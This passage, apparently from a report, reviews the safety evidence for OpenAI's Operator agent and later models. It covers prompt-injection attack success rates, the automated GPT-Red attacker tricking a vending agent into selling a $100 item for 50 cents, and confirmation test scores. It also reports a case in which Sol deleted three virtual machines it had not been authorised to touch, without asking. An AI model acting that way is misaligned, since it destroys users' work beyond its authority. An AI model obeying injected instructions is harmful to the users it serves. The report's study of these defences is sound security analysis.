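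Attacks succeeded against Operator in 7.6% of the tests, the lowest rate in the main comparison. The rate was 42.9% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Anthropic had adapted for computer use. But Operator's 7.6% rate applies only if the user stops the agent whenever the injection check raises an alarm or the agent asks to confirm a harmful step. When the researchers approved everything, as an inattentive user might, the rate rose to 30.9%.

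The success of attacks also depended on how users worded their requests. With automatic approval, attacks succeeded in 41% of tests when the user's instruction was vague and 21% when it was specific. The rate was about 1% when the user asked only for information.

Liao and colleagues also took 50 of the most successful attacks and had the agent navigate to the page itself. Operator's injection check stopped 30 of these runs, and its confirmations stopped three. Five attacks succeeded, compared with 21 when the researchers approved everything. These results support OpenAI's description of the monitor as the main defence, at least if the API's check works much like the one in the product. But the two defences together prevented only about three-quarters of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. That is well below what a recall of 99% might suggest, though a lower rate is not surprising because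 the researchers had picked attacks that worked well.

Attack success rates like these can go out of date quickly. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, reviewed earlier studies and found that the highest rates mostly came from models that had since been retired or from the weakest model in each study. Saban's own handwritten attacks failed in all 140 multi-step browser tests on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

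Saban argues that earlier attacks succeeded mainly because researchers had used automated methods to find effective wording. That doesn't explain the results of Liao and colleagues, who used a fixed template and succeeded in half of their 50 end-to-end tests against another recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. Besides testing different models, the two studies used different tasks. Saban's tasks stayed inside the browser, while Liao and colleagues let the agent act on the whole computer. Saban also found that the same models that resisted the browser attacks often followed malicious instructions in files when they worked as coding agents.

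## How the addendum was received, and what followed

Most of the press covered the 23 May model change as a product upgrade. Reporters who mentioned safety mostly repeated OpenAI's figures or its description of the safeguards.

### What reporters took from it

VentureBeat made the most use of the addendum, reporting that the model confirmed 94% of sensitive actions and all financial transactions, and that its susceptibility to prompt injection had fallen from 23% to 20%. It read these figures as progress and as a sign of OpenAI's "ongoing commitment to responsible AI deployment".

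VentureBeat didn't mention that the 94% is a score on OpenAI's own test set, not a rate among real users, or that the fall in susceptibility amounts to about one scenario. It also described "enhanced training" against harmful tasks and injections, although OpenAI had used the same datasets and techniques for the old model. It suggested that security staff could use Operator in audits and incident exercises because of its layered safeguards, but the addendum doesn't cover those uses.

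The Decoder gave none of the safety scores but added its own warning that an attacker could build a site to trick the agent into typing sensitive information into a fake login form. VentureBeat reported OpenAI's measurement of this danger but said little about the danger itself.

TechRadar's *OpenAI Operator is getting bigger brains* also omitted the safety figures and dealt mainly with the $200 price and the model's greater persistence. TechRadar expected persistence to help the agent get past login requests, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. But OpenAI had designed Operator to stop and turn to the user at logins and CAPTCHAs, so persistence is an improvement there only if the agent still does so.

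Two smaller outlets added little. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI Switches Operator to New o3 Model, Keeps GPT-4o for API* restated OpenAI's account of the safeguards, and ETCentric's *New Reasoning Model Improves Smarts of OpenAI Operator* summarised VentureBeat, TechRadar and OpenAI. None of VentureBeat, The Decoder, TechRadar and ETCentric quoted an outside expert, questioned a test result or mentioned the doubtful StrongREJECT score.

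It is hard to find comment on the addendum from safety researchers, security specialists or groups that track AI companies' transparency. Rehberger and Liao and colleagues tested Operator's security by attacking the product, but they did not review the addendum. The timing may partly explain the lack of comment. VentureBeat noted that the upgrade came at the end of a week of AI announcements from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and few people could use Operator anyway.

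### The benchmark scores

Performance was the more obvious news. The table combines the scores VentureBeat reported in May with human scores from OpenAI's January research post.

| Benchmark | Type of task | 4o Operator | o3 Operator | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Using a whole operating system | 38.1% | 42.9% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | Using copies of shops, forums and other sites | 58.1% or 48.1% | 62.9% | 78.2% |
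| GAIA | Research questions for AI assistants | 12.3% | 62.2% | not given |

VentureBeat gave the old model's WebArena score as 48.1%, but OpenAI had reported 58.1% in January. VentureBeat's OSWorld score for that model matches January's exactly, which suggests that OpenAI reused its earlier results and that someone mistyped a digit. If so, the new model gained 4.8 points on WebArena, not 14.8. OpenAI could also have rerun the test under different conditions, so the smaller gain is likely but not certain.

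VentureBeat also reported OpenAI's claim that flaws in OSWorld's automatic grading hid part of the improvement, and that the true gain might be closer to 20 points. That would be about four times the measured gain. ETCentric later described this as a possible 20-point improvement in general performance, without mentioning OSWorld or the grading problem.

If 58.1% is right, o3 Operator improved by about five points on each of the two computer-use tests and by about fifty on GAIA's research questions. This would fit a model that reasons much better than its predecessor but is only slightly better at operating a screen. The old model may also have done badly on GAIA because OpenAI built it to carry out tasks, not to answer questions.

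These benchmarks don't measure safety, and their conditions can differ considerably from the product's. In a sample OSWorld task that OpenAI published in January, the prompt gave the agent full authority to act and told it not to ask for confirmation. If OpenAI used similar wording in May, the 42.9% score came from an agent told to skip the confirmations that the 94% figure measures.

### A short supplement to a long card

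OpenAI did not explicitly defend the addendum's short format, but its reasons for carrying over o3's severe-harm rating also support that format. OpenAI had added little training and no new tools, so most of what it had learned about o3 should still have applied. Repeating all of o3's tests for every variant would slow down publication and make the changed results harder to find. OpenAI published the addendum on the day it released the model.

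The drawback is that readers have to gather the evidence themselves, finding the product tests in the January card and the biology rating in the o3 card. No critic seems to have made this complaint about the addendum specifically, but the jailbreak comparison is an example of the problem, because readers can spot the likely error only by checking scores in several other cards.

OpenAI had used the same format a week earlier, on 16 May, when it issued an addendum to the o3 card for Codex, a coding agent that also ran on a version of o3. Codex was a new product with no card of its own, so its addendum supplemented only the o3 card. The Operator addendum supplements both the o3 card and the original Operator card, and its product half depends on the Operator card, though its title doesn't mention that card. OpenAI could also argue that o3 Operator had no direct access to a coding environment,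 whereas Codex was built to write and run code.

OpenAI's later supplement *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, covers updated versions of two models it had released in July. OpenAI kept the July safeguards and referred readers to the earlier card for details, but it tested the updated models' dangerous capabilities again and published the results. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI had written only that o3 Operator did worse than o3 in biology. The stakes were higher in 2026 because OpenAI was already treating both of the later models as High in biology and cybersecurity.

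OpenAI has also made baselines easier to find. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, includes several earlier models in most safety tables, with scores from their latest versions. OpenAI warns that the scores in its disallowed-content table are generally not comparable with scores from elsewhere, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI couldn't have done all of this in May 2025, because its testing systems no longer supported new tests on 4o Operator.

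In *GPT-5.6*, the AI blogger thezvi called the July card "a light read" and complained that OpenAI's cards omit much that Anthropic's include. He was writing about a full system card more than a year after the addendum, so his criticism doesn't show what he would have thought of a five-page document.

### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

o3 Operator was OpenAI's newest browser agent for only eight weeks. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's ability to use websites with deep research, a tool that searches many sources and writes a report. OpenAI shut down Operator as a separate product later that summer.

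The security problem carried over to OpenAI's next products. In October the company launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to Fortune (2025), several researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could change what the browser's agent did. Brave, a rival browser company, warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks. In December OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

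### Confirmations in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was reporting both risks in system cards for its general models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has separate sections on confirmations during computer use and on prompt injection, as does the July card for GPT-5.6.

| Confirmation test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
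| High-stakes communication | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Other confirmations | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |

OpenAI does not say how many cases it tested, so the two-point drop for Sol and Terra on financial transactions could be noise. The breakdown is still more useful than a single average, because a missed confirmation before a payment usually matters more than one before a minor change. These scores are not comparable with o3 Operator's 94%, since nothing in the card indicates that the test is the same.

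OpenAI has also changed how it sets the rules for when a model should ask the user for confirmation. Operator learned these rules during training, whereas GPT-5.6 learns to follow a written policy in the system message, which OpenAI can correct quickly without retraining the model. Developers can also supply their own policy, while OpenAI's platform rules cover high-risk actions. A user's protection now depends partly on how well a developer writes the policy.

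The July card also describes a test that the addendum lacked. OpenAI uses it to check whether a second model can detect needless confirmation questions by reading the agent's reasoning, not to measure how often the agent asks them.

To measure mistakes, OpenAI reports testing whether coding agents overwrite changes that a user makes to the files while the agent is working. Sol avoided overwriting them 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI counted only runs in which the agent also completed the task correctly, both models scored 44%.

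OpenAI found a related problem in its internal use of Sol. Seriously unwanted actions were still rare, but Sol took them more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspected that part of the cause was the model's greater persistence, a trait that had been one of o3 Operator's selling points a year earlier. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

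### Prompt injection in 2026

The July card covers two groups of injection attacks. The first targets connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. Sol resisted essentially all of these attacks, while GPT-5.1, a model from the previous year, had resisted 65%. The second group uses stronger attacks delivered through web search and other tools. Sol resisted 91% of these, and GPT-5.1 resisted 42%.

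These attacks come in text that a tool returns to the model. Operator read web pages from screenshots, and OpenAI gives no separate result in that section for agents that work this way. The connector test also uses known attacks, so a perfect score may mainly mean that the test has become too easy.

OpenAI added harder tests to the card on 3 August. They use GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to invent attacks by rewarding it whenever it got another model to break higher-priority instructions (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol in chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, web pages, files or tool responses, the average success rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

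An automated attacker can keep looking for new weaknesses, unlike a fixed list of 31 old failures. But OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the models may resist this attacker better than one they weren't trained against. TechRepublic similarly called for independent tests because all the results came from OpenAI's own evaluation framework. It also pointed out that the percentages describe attempts in a test, not the chance of a breach in real use.

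Costly failures can still occur when the average is low. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. GPT-Red got Vendy to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI released a newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol and less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data while browsing. The overview gives no figures for either claim and refers readers to the full card. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, according to the card's change log. The card now states that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

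Alongside the model training, OpenAI has added limits that still apply when a prompt injection succeeds. In June 2026 it offered all logged-in users Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services to reduce the ways a successful injection can send data out (OpenAI, 2026). In September it let developers' agents use a browser it hosts, with the developer's application handling sign-in and approving access to websites (OpenAI, 2026).

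Purchases have changed in a similar way. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes, announced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November. Wallet shows the user the merchant, items, total and card before the agent pays, and the user then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. This approval is part of the payment itself, so it doesn't depend on the model triggering it, as Operator's confirmation did. The user still has to notice if the agent has picked the wrong item.
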